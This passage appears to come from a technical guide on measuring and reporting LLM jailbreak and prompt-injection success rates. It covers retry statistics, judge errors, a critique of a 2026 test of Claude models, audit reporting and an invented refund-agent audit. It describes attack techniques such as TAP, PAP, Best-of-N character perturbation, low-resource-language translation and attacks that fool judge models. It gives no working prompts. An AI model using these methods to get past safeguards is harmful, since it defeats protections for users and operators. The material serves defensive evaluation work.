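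Poorly chosen prompts can make a test invalid before anyone judges a reply. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a large jailbreak study had used to test for violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. Complying would clearly break the rules for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden, rather than telling it to do so. A high success rate on such prompts is little evidence that a model is unsafe.

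### Repeated attempts

If every try at a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, that comes to about 63% over 100 tries. But prompts usually differ in how likely they are to succeed. If 1% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 1% with one try and still 1% with 100. A test with one try per prompt can't distinguish these two cases. For $n$ prompts with separate chances $p_i$, the expected rate is

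$$\text{ASR}(K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big]$$

Chouldechova and colleagues showed this effect on Llama 2 chat models. They submitted 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak and collected 49 replies per request at each of 49 settings, plus some at higher temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which was often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

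Repeating an unaltered request is therefore a strong attack. When each request was given 50 replies at a high temperature, 83% of the unaltered requests from another study succeeded on the smaller Llama 2 model. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88% with about as many tries, though with a different judge. A tester who allows a jailbreak 50 tries should also try the plain request 50 times, to avoid crediting the jailbreak with the effect of repetition.

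The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that makes random changes to the text did worse on the first try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies each, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32% with one reply each. When each attack had at most five replies per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also had only one starting point in this second comparison,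 down from five, so the limit on replies may not fully explain its drop.

Testing thousands of tries per request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues predict the results from a smaller test. They assume that the chances $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, the share of requests still unbroken then shrinks by a simple rule:

$$1-\text{ASR}(N)\approx\big(1-\text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

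Here $n$ is the number of tries in the test, $N$ is the larger number of tries the tester wants a prediction for, and the tester estimates $\alpha$ from the results. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, it should succeed on about 80% within 1,000. Feng and colleagues report an average error of 1.66 percentage points for predictions of this kind, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method, although their introduction gives the first figure as 1.25.

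This rule implies that every request eventually succeeds, which may be false. In the tests in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every try, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. The paper therefore assumes that some requests have no chance of success, so the predicted rate levels off below 100%. A hundred tries can't distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000, so predictions far beyond the tested range depend on this assumption.

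Counting a request as broken after one success is appropriate when the attacker can retry freely. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also discusses a stricter count, which measures how dependable an attack is by requiring every try to succeed. A request with a 90% chance per try is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but has a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. If the attacker gets only one try, the relevant figure is the average success rate per try.

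### When no attack succeeds

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper confidence limit after 300 trials with no successes is therefore about 1%. When there are no successes, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, which gives 3% for 100 trials and 0.1% for 3,000.

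When every attempt fails, some software prints an interval from 0% to 0% because it estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an exact upper limit of 3.6% for such a case. This matches the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for 100 requests, which is slightly higher than the one-sided limit used above.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a tester tries 10 requests 30 times each, and none succeeds. That makes 300 trials but only 10 requests, and at 95% confidence up to 26% of similar requests could still succeed within 30 tries. The limit applies only to the attack the tester used, since 3,000 failures of a weak attack don't bound the success rate of a better one.

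### How judges distort the count

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The others were a trained classifier and Qwen3-30B, a language model instructed to rate how specific and convincing each reply was. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% with the phrase list, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B. In 31 of its 50 final replies, Vicuna only translated the request back into English, which involves no refusal but gives an attacker nothing. But the classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on another attack, DeepInception, for which it recorded no successes and Qwen3-30B recorded a rate of 37.3%.

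The effect of a judge's errors can be calculated. Let $\alpha$ now stand for the true success rate, $T$ for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $F$ for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

$$\text{reported ASR}=T\alpha+F(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if $T$ is 76% and $F$ is 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both. A tester who knows $T$ and $F$ for each system can recover the true rate as $(\text{reported ASR}-F)/(T-F)$, which gives 50% in both cases.

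False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 1%, $T$ is 90% and $F$ is 5%, the reported rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a model that gives 100 harmless replies to every request will appear to break on 63% of requests. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 100 times, the measured success rate was 100% with the phrase list, 80% with the classifier and 50% with Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers informally estimated the rate at about 42% from their own reading.

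### Attacks that exploit the scorer

An attack that uses a judge to choose or improve its outputs may succeed by fooling the judge instead of the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with 6,642 human-labelled replies from four open models. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, submits a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. People didn't find the replies consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed.

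The paper also tested four judge models on a set of these replies, half of them harmful, and found them on average only slightly better than a coin flip. But people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged. The sample therefore left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and the four judges would probably do much better on all replies. The paper also contradicts itself on how many flagged replies were harmful. It gives 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper adds that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. If so, only about 22% of the flagged replies were harmful.

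Multiplying the reported success rate by the precision is a rough correction. It works if each request has one flagged reply. If a request has five flagged replies, each with an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71%. The correction also ignores successes that the judge missed.

Adding more judges may not help. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still wrong. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that attackers can manipulate judge models, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Judge errors can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence with an output filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly, because the judge also misses the harmful replies that get past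 the filter.

### Checking a judge against people

A judge that worked well in its developer's tests may work badly on a new system or attack, so the tester should check it on replies from the current test:

1. Write down what counts as a success, with borderline examples. The criterion should state, for instance, whether dangerous instructions count if they wouldn't work.
2. For each system and attack, draw a random sample of replies that the judge flagged and another of replies that it didn't.
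3. Have at least two people label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict or the system's name. They should read the whole reply and have the expertise to judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.
4. Calculate $T$ and $F$ separately for each system and attack, giving each sample a weight that matches its share of all replies.
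5. Run the judge again on the same replies, and on copies with different formatting. If its verdicts change, it is unstable.

Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because a judge that wrongly flags ten replies and misses ten others will produce the right success rate by accident. The sample of unflagged replies needs to be large. If the judge left 15,000 replies unflagged and people find nothing harmful in a random 300, it could still have missed about 150 successes. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend using a different judge from the one that guided the attack, and checking the judge again whenever its underlying model changes.

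### A 2026 test of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. The four families of attack were PAIR and TAP, which are model-led searches; PAP, which rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive; and H4RM3L, a set of six fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates. During each attack, a scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed the flagged replies, and an attack counted as successful if at least four judges agreed.

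Only TAP and PAP ran in full on all three models. The table gives the results for those two attacks, with the shares of non-empty replies recalculated for each.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP only | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP only | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks, at least one judge says "harmful" | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
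| Both attacks, all five judges say "harmful" | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Non-empty replies, TAP | about 84% | about 52% | about 73% |
| Non-empty replies, PAP | about 98% | about 61% | about 80% |
| Success rate among non-empty replies, TAP | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Success rate among non-empty replies, PAP | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Each combined rate comes from 15,652 attempts, so sampling error is less than about half a percentage point. The main doubts are about what the rates measure.

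H4RM3L, which uses fixed disguises, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Each disguise counts as a separate attempt, while a whole TAP search counts as one. If the 80 successes on Opus 4.8 all involved different requests, at least one disguise worked on 1.02% of requests. That is six times the reported rate but still far below TAP's 8.52%, so the finding that searches work much better than fixed disguises still holds.

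The share of the 6,840 flagged attempts that each of the five judges called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged 80% of them not harmful, and each of those could count as a success only if the other four judges all called it harmful. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two judges were enough, and Fable 5.1 had the highest when three or more had to agree.

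Franco argues that using the same judges for every model preserves the differences between models. As the formula above shows, this is true only if the judges make similar errors on each model. In a small sample of Fable 5.1's replies to PAP, about a fifth of the confirmed successes began like refusals but then provided the harmful content. If judges often misread such replies, and one model writes more of them, the comparison will be biased. Nobody has checked a large sample of the main results by hand.

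**Refusals.** The study reports that Opus 4.8 gave non-empty replies to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. These shares combine TAP and PAP, while the success rates are separate for each attack. Dividing the TAP success rates by the combined shares therefore gives 9.4%, 9.0% and 11.5%, which don't match the study's rates among non-empty replies. The table gives a separate share for each attack, calculated by dividing its overall success rate by its success rate among non-empty replies. These separate shares average out to the reported ones.

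Franco concludes from the success rates among non-empty replies that Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP is largely a matter of refusing more often. But the two models replied to different sets of requests, and the ones Fable 5 left unanswered may have been the easiest to exploit or the most dangerous. Empty replies also protect against the attacker. Suppose one model answers 100 requests and gives 10 harmful replies, while another answers 50 and gives 5. Both have a 10% rate among answered requests, but the attacker gets half as many harmful replies from the second. Whether Fable 5's empty replies are worthwhile overall depends on how often it also leaves honest requests unanswered, which this study didn't measure. A non-empty reply may itself be a written refusal, so the share of empty replies doesn't measure refusals precisely.

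Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, using a newer attacker model, Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B. The study argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for all attacks, whereas the rate rose far more under PAP than under TAP. But a stronger attacker might help PAP more, because PAP depends on a single rewrite, while TAP can recover from a poor first attempt. The study also describes the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under TAP as "exactly zero" among non-empty replies, but its figures are 9.74% and 12.07%.

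The scorer that guides TAP also changed. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the successes it flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% for Fable 5 and 54.4% for Opus 4.8. An attack that stops at a false success loses the chance to find a real one, so the earlier scorer may have lowered the results for the two older models. A stricter scorer may also miss real successes, which the judges never see, so the net effect is unclear. Running the new attacker and scorer on Fable 5 would help to clarify it, but Franco hasn't done this.

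The PAIR campaign was unfinished. It covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 7.66%, and 27 for Fable 5, with a success rate of 4.70%. Franco calls the Fable 5 figure a lower bound. The number of successes, 177, is a lower bound, since more attempts could only add to it. The rate is not, because it is calculated only over the requests PAIR tried, and the rest could have raised or lowered it. The comparison between the models also depends on the mix of requests. On ethical and social harms, PAIR succeeded more often against Fable 5 (9.2% of requests) than against Opus 4.8 (6.4%).

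The best-supported comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under TAP and PAP, because the requests, attacker, scorer and judges were the same. Fable 5.1 seems much easier to persuade than Fable 5, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Even a reliable overall ranking wouldn't show which model is safest for a particular use. For example, on cybersecurity requests, TAP and PAP together succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 did worse overall.

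### Comparing versions, defences and vendors

To compare two versions of a system, the tester should run both again with the same requests, settings, attacker model, scorer and query budget. Old results are a poor substitute if any of these has changed. The tester should also put equal effort into adapting the attack to each version, since an attack tuned on the old version may fail on the new one even if the new one is no more robust.

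Testing both versions on the same requests also makes it easier to judge whether a difference is due to chance. Suppose 30 of 300 requests break the old version and 20 break the new one. If 15 requests break both, then 15 break only the old version and 5 break only the new one. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the versions were equally robust. If no request breaks both, the split is 30 to 20, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 20% of the time. The success rates are the same in both cases, so the tester has to keep the result for each request to tell them apart.

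The natural way to test a defence is to compare the same model with and without it. The tester should adapt the attack to each version, use a judge that doesn't resemble the defence's own filter, and run honest requests through both versions. Success rates at several numbers of tries are more informative than a single rate, because a defence that only delays the attacker will look good at 10 tries and poor at 1,000.

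Comparing vendors is harder because their products differ in more ways. One vendor's service may return an empty reply where another's writes a refusal, and their rules about what to refuse may differ. The buyer therefore needs one written criterion for success, based on its own use of the product, and a judge checked separately on each vendor's replies. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judge models tend to favour their own outputs, so a judge from one of the competing vendors is a poor choice. The requests should reflect the attacks the buyer expects, and the report should give results for the most harmful kinds separately.

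Even within one product, a higher success rate for hate speech than for fraud may only mean that the hate-speech requests were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Success rates that vendors publish from their own tests are also a poor basis for ranking products, because those tests may use different requests, attacks and judges.

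## What an audit report should state

An audit report has to explain how the auditors obtained the attack success rate, so that readers can judge whether the attacks could have found a weakness and other auditors can repeat the test.

### The contents and the reasons for them

The report should first identify the exact system: the model version, its instructions, each filter and its threshold, the tools, the spending limits and the dates of the test. It should also include settings that look minor. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that some services let users adjust settings such as temperature, and some return probabilities as well as text. Either can make an attack easier. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible in another, so auditors should also say how many times they ran each attack.

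The threat model comes next, and the sheet described earlier is enough.

Readers also need to know what the auditors could see, who paid them and whether the operator could edit their findings. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models privately for AI developers, also publishes the results of public tests in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. It says it funds these tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It also developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes its own models. A reader comparing Nvidia's models with others should know this, although it doesn't show bias.

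For each attack, the report should give the budget, the settings and how the auditors chose them. Carlini and colleagues note that different settings can change a success rate by an order of magnitude. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of near-identical attacks that nobody adapted to the defence.

The report should also include adaptive attacks that failed. The next auditor can then see which ideas are still untried, and readers can distinguish a defence that withstood ten serious attempts from one that nobody really tried to break. The report should also include the diagnostic checks, such as whether the attack works on an undefended copy.

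An audit report should give an uncertainty interval for its results and list which attacks succeeded on each test case. Carlini and colleagues say this list prevents uninformative comparisons in which system A does better against one attack and system B against another. The report should also give a separate success rate for each type of harm. If a tenth of the test cases involve paying a stranger and all the successful attacks are among them, an overall success rate of 1% means a rate of 10% for that harm.

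Alongside these results, the report should state how the defence affects honest users. If a filter can reject inputs, one pair of figures isn't enough, because the operator can change the threshold. The same filter might catch 70% of attacks while blocking 1% of honest messages at one threshold, and catch 90% while blocking 8% at another. Carlini and colleagues suggest a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows this trade-off at every threshold. NIST also recommends measuring robustness and ordinary performance together. A new version that improves one but worsens the other isn't clearly better overall.

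The auditors should list what they didn't test, any trials they discarded, and what they have published or withheld. If they don't say that they left out images, for example, a reader may assume that they tested images and found no problem.

### A one-page example

The table shows an invented report on the shop's support agent from the threat-model sheets. The attacker is again a customer who has no right to a refund.

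| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Support agent 4.2, unchanged from 2 to 13 November 2026; temperature 0.5; message filter at threshold 0.7; automatic refunds up to $100 |
| Claim under test | "The system is 99% robust" |
| Attacker's limits | 20 conversations of 30 messages per order; knows the published refund rules |
| Auditors | An outside firm on a fixed fee; the shop could correct facts but not findings; full access to a test copy |
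| Test cases | 100 invented orders with no right to a refund |
| Success | The payment log shows a refund |
| Attacks on each order | 4 conversations with published prompts; 8 with texts from an evolutionary search, after 800 practice queries on a copy without limits; 8 by human testers |
| Adaptive attempts | Worked: spreading the request over many messages. Failed: posing as staff; switching to Spanish |
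| Checks | Without the refund rules, the agent paid 20 of 20 direct requests. With the filter off, the search texts worked on 31 orders. Only one order was first broken in the last five conversations |
| Orders broken | Published prompts 2; search 11; human testers 9; at least one of these 17 of 100 (95% interval 10–26%) |
| By harm | Late returns 12 of 50 (13–38%); false claims of non-delivery 5 of 30 (6–35%); refunds to a stranger's card 0 of 20 (0–17%) |
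| Honest requests | The agent completed 372 of 400 with the filter on and 384 with it off; the filter wrongly blocked 12 |
| Not tested | Refunds above $100, which staff approve; text planted in reviews or emails; images; languages other than English and Spanish |
| Publication | Public: method, counts and results per order. Private: the working texts, which the shop and the model's developer have |

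The three attacks share the customer's budget of 20 conversations. The auditors ran every attack on every order, even after one had succeeded, so they could count each attack's successes separately.

### Rewriting "99% robust"

Suppose the vendor sent the agent 300 published attack prompts, once each, and three of them produced a forbidden refund. The vendor's own evidence then supports this claim:

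> We sent each of 300 published attack prompts once to version 4.2 of the agent. It paid three forbidden refunds (1%, 95% interval 0.2–2.9%). We did not adapt the prompts to this agent.

After the audit, the claim should read:

> In November 2026, auditors obtained forbidden refunds of up to $100 on 17 of 100 test orders (95% interval 10–26%), using at most 20 conversations per order. They had practised on an unrestricted copy of version 4.2. Better attacks might succeed more often.

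Reporting "83% robust" would be no better than reporting "99% robust", because the auditors showed only that their own attacks failed on the other 83 orders. A customer without a copy to practise on would probably succeed less often than the auditors did, so the auditors have to state in the claim that they had one.

Published figures need the same scrutiny. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in outside content. A reader can't tell from these percentages alone how many tries the attacker had or whether anyone adapted the attacks to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had already saturated commonly used robustness tests. A score near 100% on one of those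 tests is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Gray Swan's results show how much the wording matters. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks" as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If 2.3% is the share of test cases that at least one of the 15 attacks broke, Gemini did very well. If it is the average success rate of a single attack and the attacks succeed independently, someone who tries all 15 has about a 29% chance of succeeding at least once.

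### Which omissions matter

Missing details weaken a claim of robustness more than they weaken a report of a successful attack. If the payment log shows a forbidden refund, the agent has a weakness, even if the auditors forgot to record the sampling temperature.

Carlini and colleagues separate flaws that can invalidate a claim from lesser pitfalls. The severe flaws include a vague threat model, attacks that ignore part of the defence, missing results on ordinary inputs and failure to release the code and model. The release requirement suits research better than audits, since an auditor usually can't publish another company's model. Giving a second auditor access serves much the same purpose.

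The table applies this distinction to audits of deployed systems.

| Missing from the report | Effect on a claim of robustness |
|---|---|
| System version | Voids it, because nobody can tell which system the figures describe |
| Attacker's goal or limits | Voids it, because no result could refute it |
| Adaptive attacks | Voids it; the figures describe only the fixed attacks |
| Evidence that the attack could work | Voids it, because a broken test would give the same result |
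| Definition of success, or number of trials | Voids it, because the percentage has no clear meaning |
| Results on honest requests | Voids it as a reason to deploy the system, which may simply refuse too much |
| Some languages, harms or types of input | Narrows it to the ones in the test |
| Long searches or full access | Narrows it to attackers with the same budget and access |
| Uncertainty interval | Leaves its precision unclear, though a reader can often calculate the interval from the counts |
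| Who paid | Neither voids nor narrows it, but makes a second test more valuable |

A reader should also check whether anyone has found a better attack since the report came out. Carlini and colleagues say that if a developer claimed 99% accuracy under attack and later work reduced it to 80%, people should quote the 80% figure.

### When to test again

A new model version needs a complete new test, even if its instructions and filters stay the same, because the old attacks were tuned to the old model. After a change to a filter or its threshold, the auditors can start by rerunning the collection of past attacks and honest requests. They then need to run a new adaptive search against the filter. A small edit to the agent's instructions may need only the collection and a short search, followed by a longer test if either finds something new.

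A new tool changes what an attacker can gain, so the auditors have to revise the threat model first. Suppose the support agent can now change delivery addresses. A customer who could previously trick it into a harmless promise might now divert someone else's parcel, and the old refund tests provide no evidence about that.

Results also go out of date even when the system stays the same. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks keep appearing. A report should therefore give an expiry date and list events that would invalidate it sooner, such as a leak of the agent's instructions or a published attack on a similar defence.

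Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the EU's new rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Moving a filter's threshold might not count as a significant design change, but it can still make an audit's results obsolete.

### What official texts ask for

**The EU AI Act.** The European Commission's *Article 15* covers high-risk systems. Its passage on robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate", so a company that reads only the robustness passage will miss the duty most relevant to this kind of test. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare robustness under attack. It also doesn't specify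 an attack, a budget or a pass mark. This wording predates the July 2026 amendment, so providers should check it against the amended Act.

The amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment, so the earlier date matters for the bank's loan-scoring model. Legal 500 stresses that both dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late.

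The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has listed for this purpose. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Until the others appear, companies have to rely on less official guidance. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* has a yes-or-no checklist, and one item is whether the company has completed and recorded robustness tests. A company could answer "yes" after a static test that found nothing, so readers still need to read the report itself.

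**General-purpose models.** Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both this article and Article 15. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds detail and calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. According to the European Parliament's briefing, following the Code doesn't create a presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard does. A sample framework from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows what a developer might commit to, including published model reports and independent assessments before and after a model goes on the market.

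ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of methods, and Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, including proofs like the certificates described earlier. Formal methods are useful for small classifiers but much less useful for an agent that reads free text.

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) notes that results in this field are routinely impossible to compare because they rest on different assumptions and methods. It recommends that people who propose a defence also try to break it, but it doesn't prescribe a report format.

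The AI Security Institute's principles come closest to the contents above. They ask developers to:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally with the attackers and assumptions they have in mind.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence, using third parties to gather or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
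5. Argue from the evidence and the plan that the safeguards meet the requirements.

The evidence may include both red-teaming and static tests, so a reader should check which the final argument relies on. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example safety case, a structured argument that connects test results to the decision to deploy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. This helps readers judge how independent an assessment was, but not how strong its attacks were.

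### Two system cards from late 2026

AI developers describe their own tests in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on 22 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October. Both cover jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Anthropic's executive summary states that the tests of the model's behavior as an agent ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, so those results describe the model rather than the product. On prompt injection, the summary reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test. This comparison doesn't show the level of risk, because it would be equally true if the attack success rate had fallen from 40% to 39% or from 1% to zero.

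The summary also covers how the safeguards affect honest users. Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests in the standard tests, but Anthropic has temporarily made its cyber safeguards more cautious while it works to reduce their false alarms. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The strength of that finding depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

OpenAI's card has separate sections for jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. This makes it easier to match each result to an attacker, since a user who can keep talking has more chances than one who sends a single message. The OpenAI scores that Cross reports are absolute, which makes them more useful to a buyer than a comparison with an older model. The buyer still needs the number of attempts per case and the strength of the attack to estimate risk from these scores.

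A buyer can't rank the two models from Anthropic's comparison and OpenAI's percentages. The entries to look for in both cards are the attack budget, the adaptive attempts and the results for each harm.

### Publishing attacks

Publishing the attacks lets other people check the work. Carlini and colleagues argue that even careful evaluations can have subtle but fundamental flaws, and that releasing the code and model is one of the best ways to get them corrected. When Athalye and colleagues examined the nine ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. The AI risk research institute MIRI (2024) recommends that safety documentation be public by default so that experts and the wider community can criticise it. Publication also warns other operators of similar systems.

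However, a working attack text is much easier to misuse than a description of a method. Anyone can paste it into the product, and it may work on other products built on the same model. NIST accepts that limiting the release of information can make attacks harder, though it can also hinder legitimate uses.

Publishing the test itself carries a different risk, because a developer can train a model to pass it. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the UK institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results. Outsiders then have to trust the institute's methods because they can't check them.

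Auditors can publish some details and restrict access to others. MIRI suggests stating who should receive each document and checking before release whether any details are dangerous. The AI Security Institute proposes sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and publishing a version that may be redacted. For most audits, the public version can include the method, settings, counts and results for each case, while the operator, the model's developer and a second auditor receive the working texts.

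The auditors can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld file, a short code computed from its contents. When they release the file, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. Security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing it, and the same delay could work here. Some test cases should stay private even from the operator, so that the next audit can include attacks the system hasn't been trained on.

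Delaying publication makes sense only if a fix will make the material harmless. The shop can stop late-return refunds by having its payment software check the date, and the attack texts are then of little use against it. If a jailbreak has produced instructions for a weapon, fixing the model doesn't make the instructions any safer, so the auditors should never publish them. They can still report how many such replies they obtained and let a cleared specialist verify the count.
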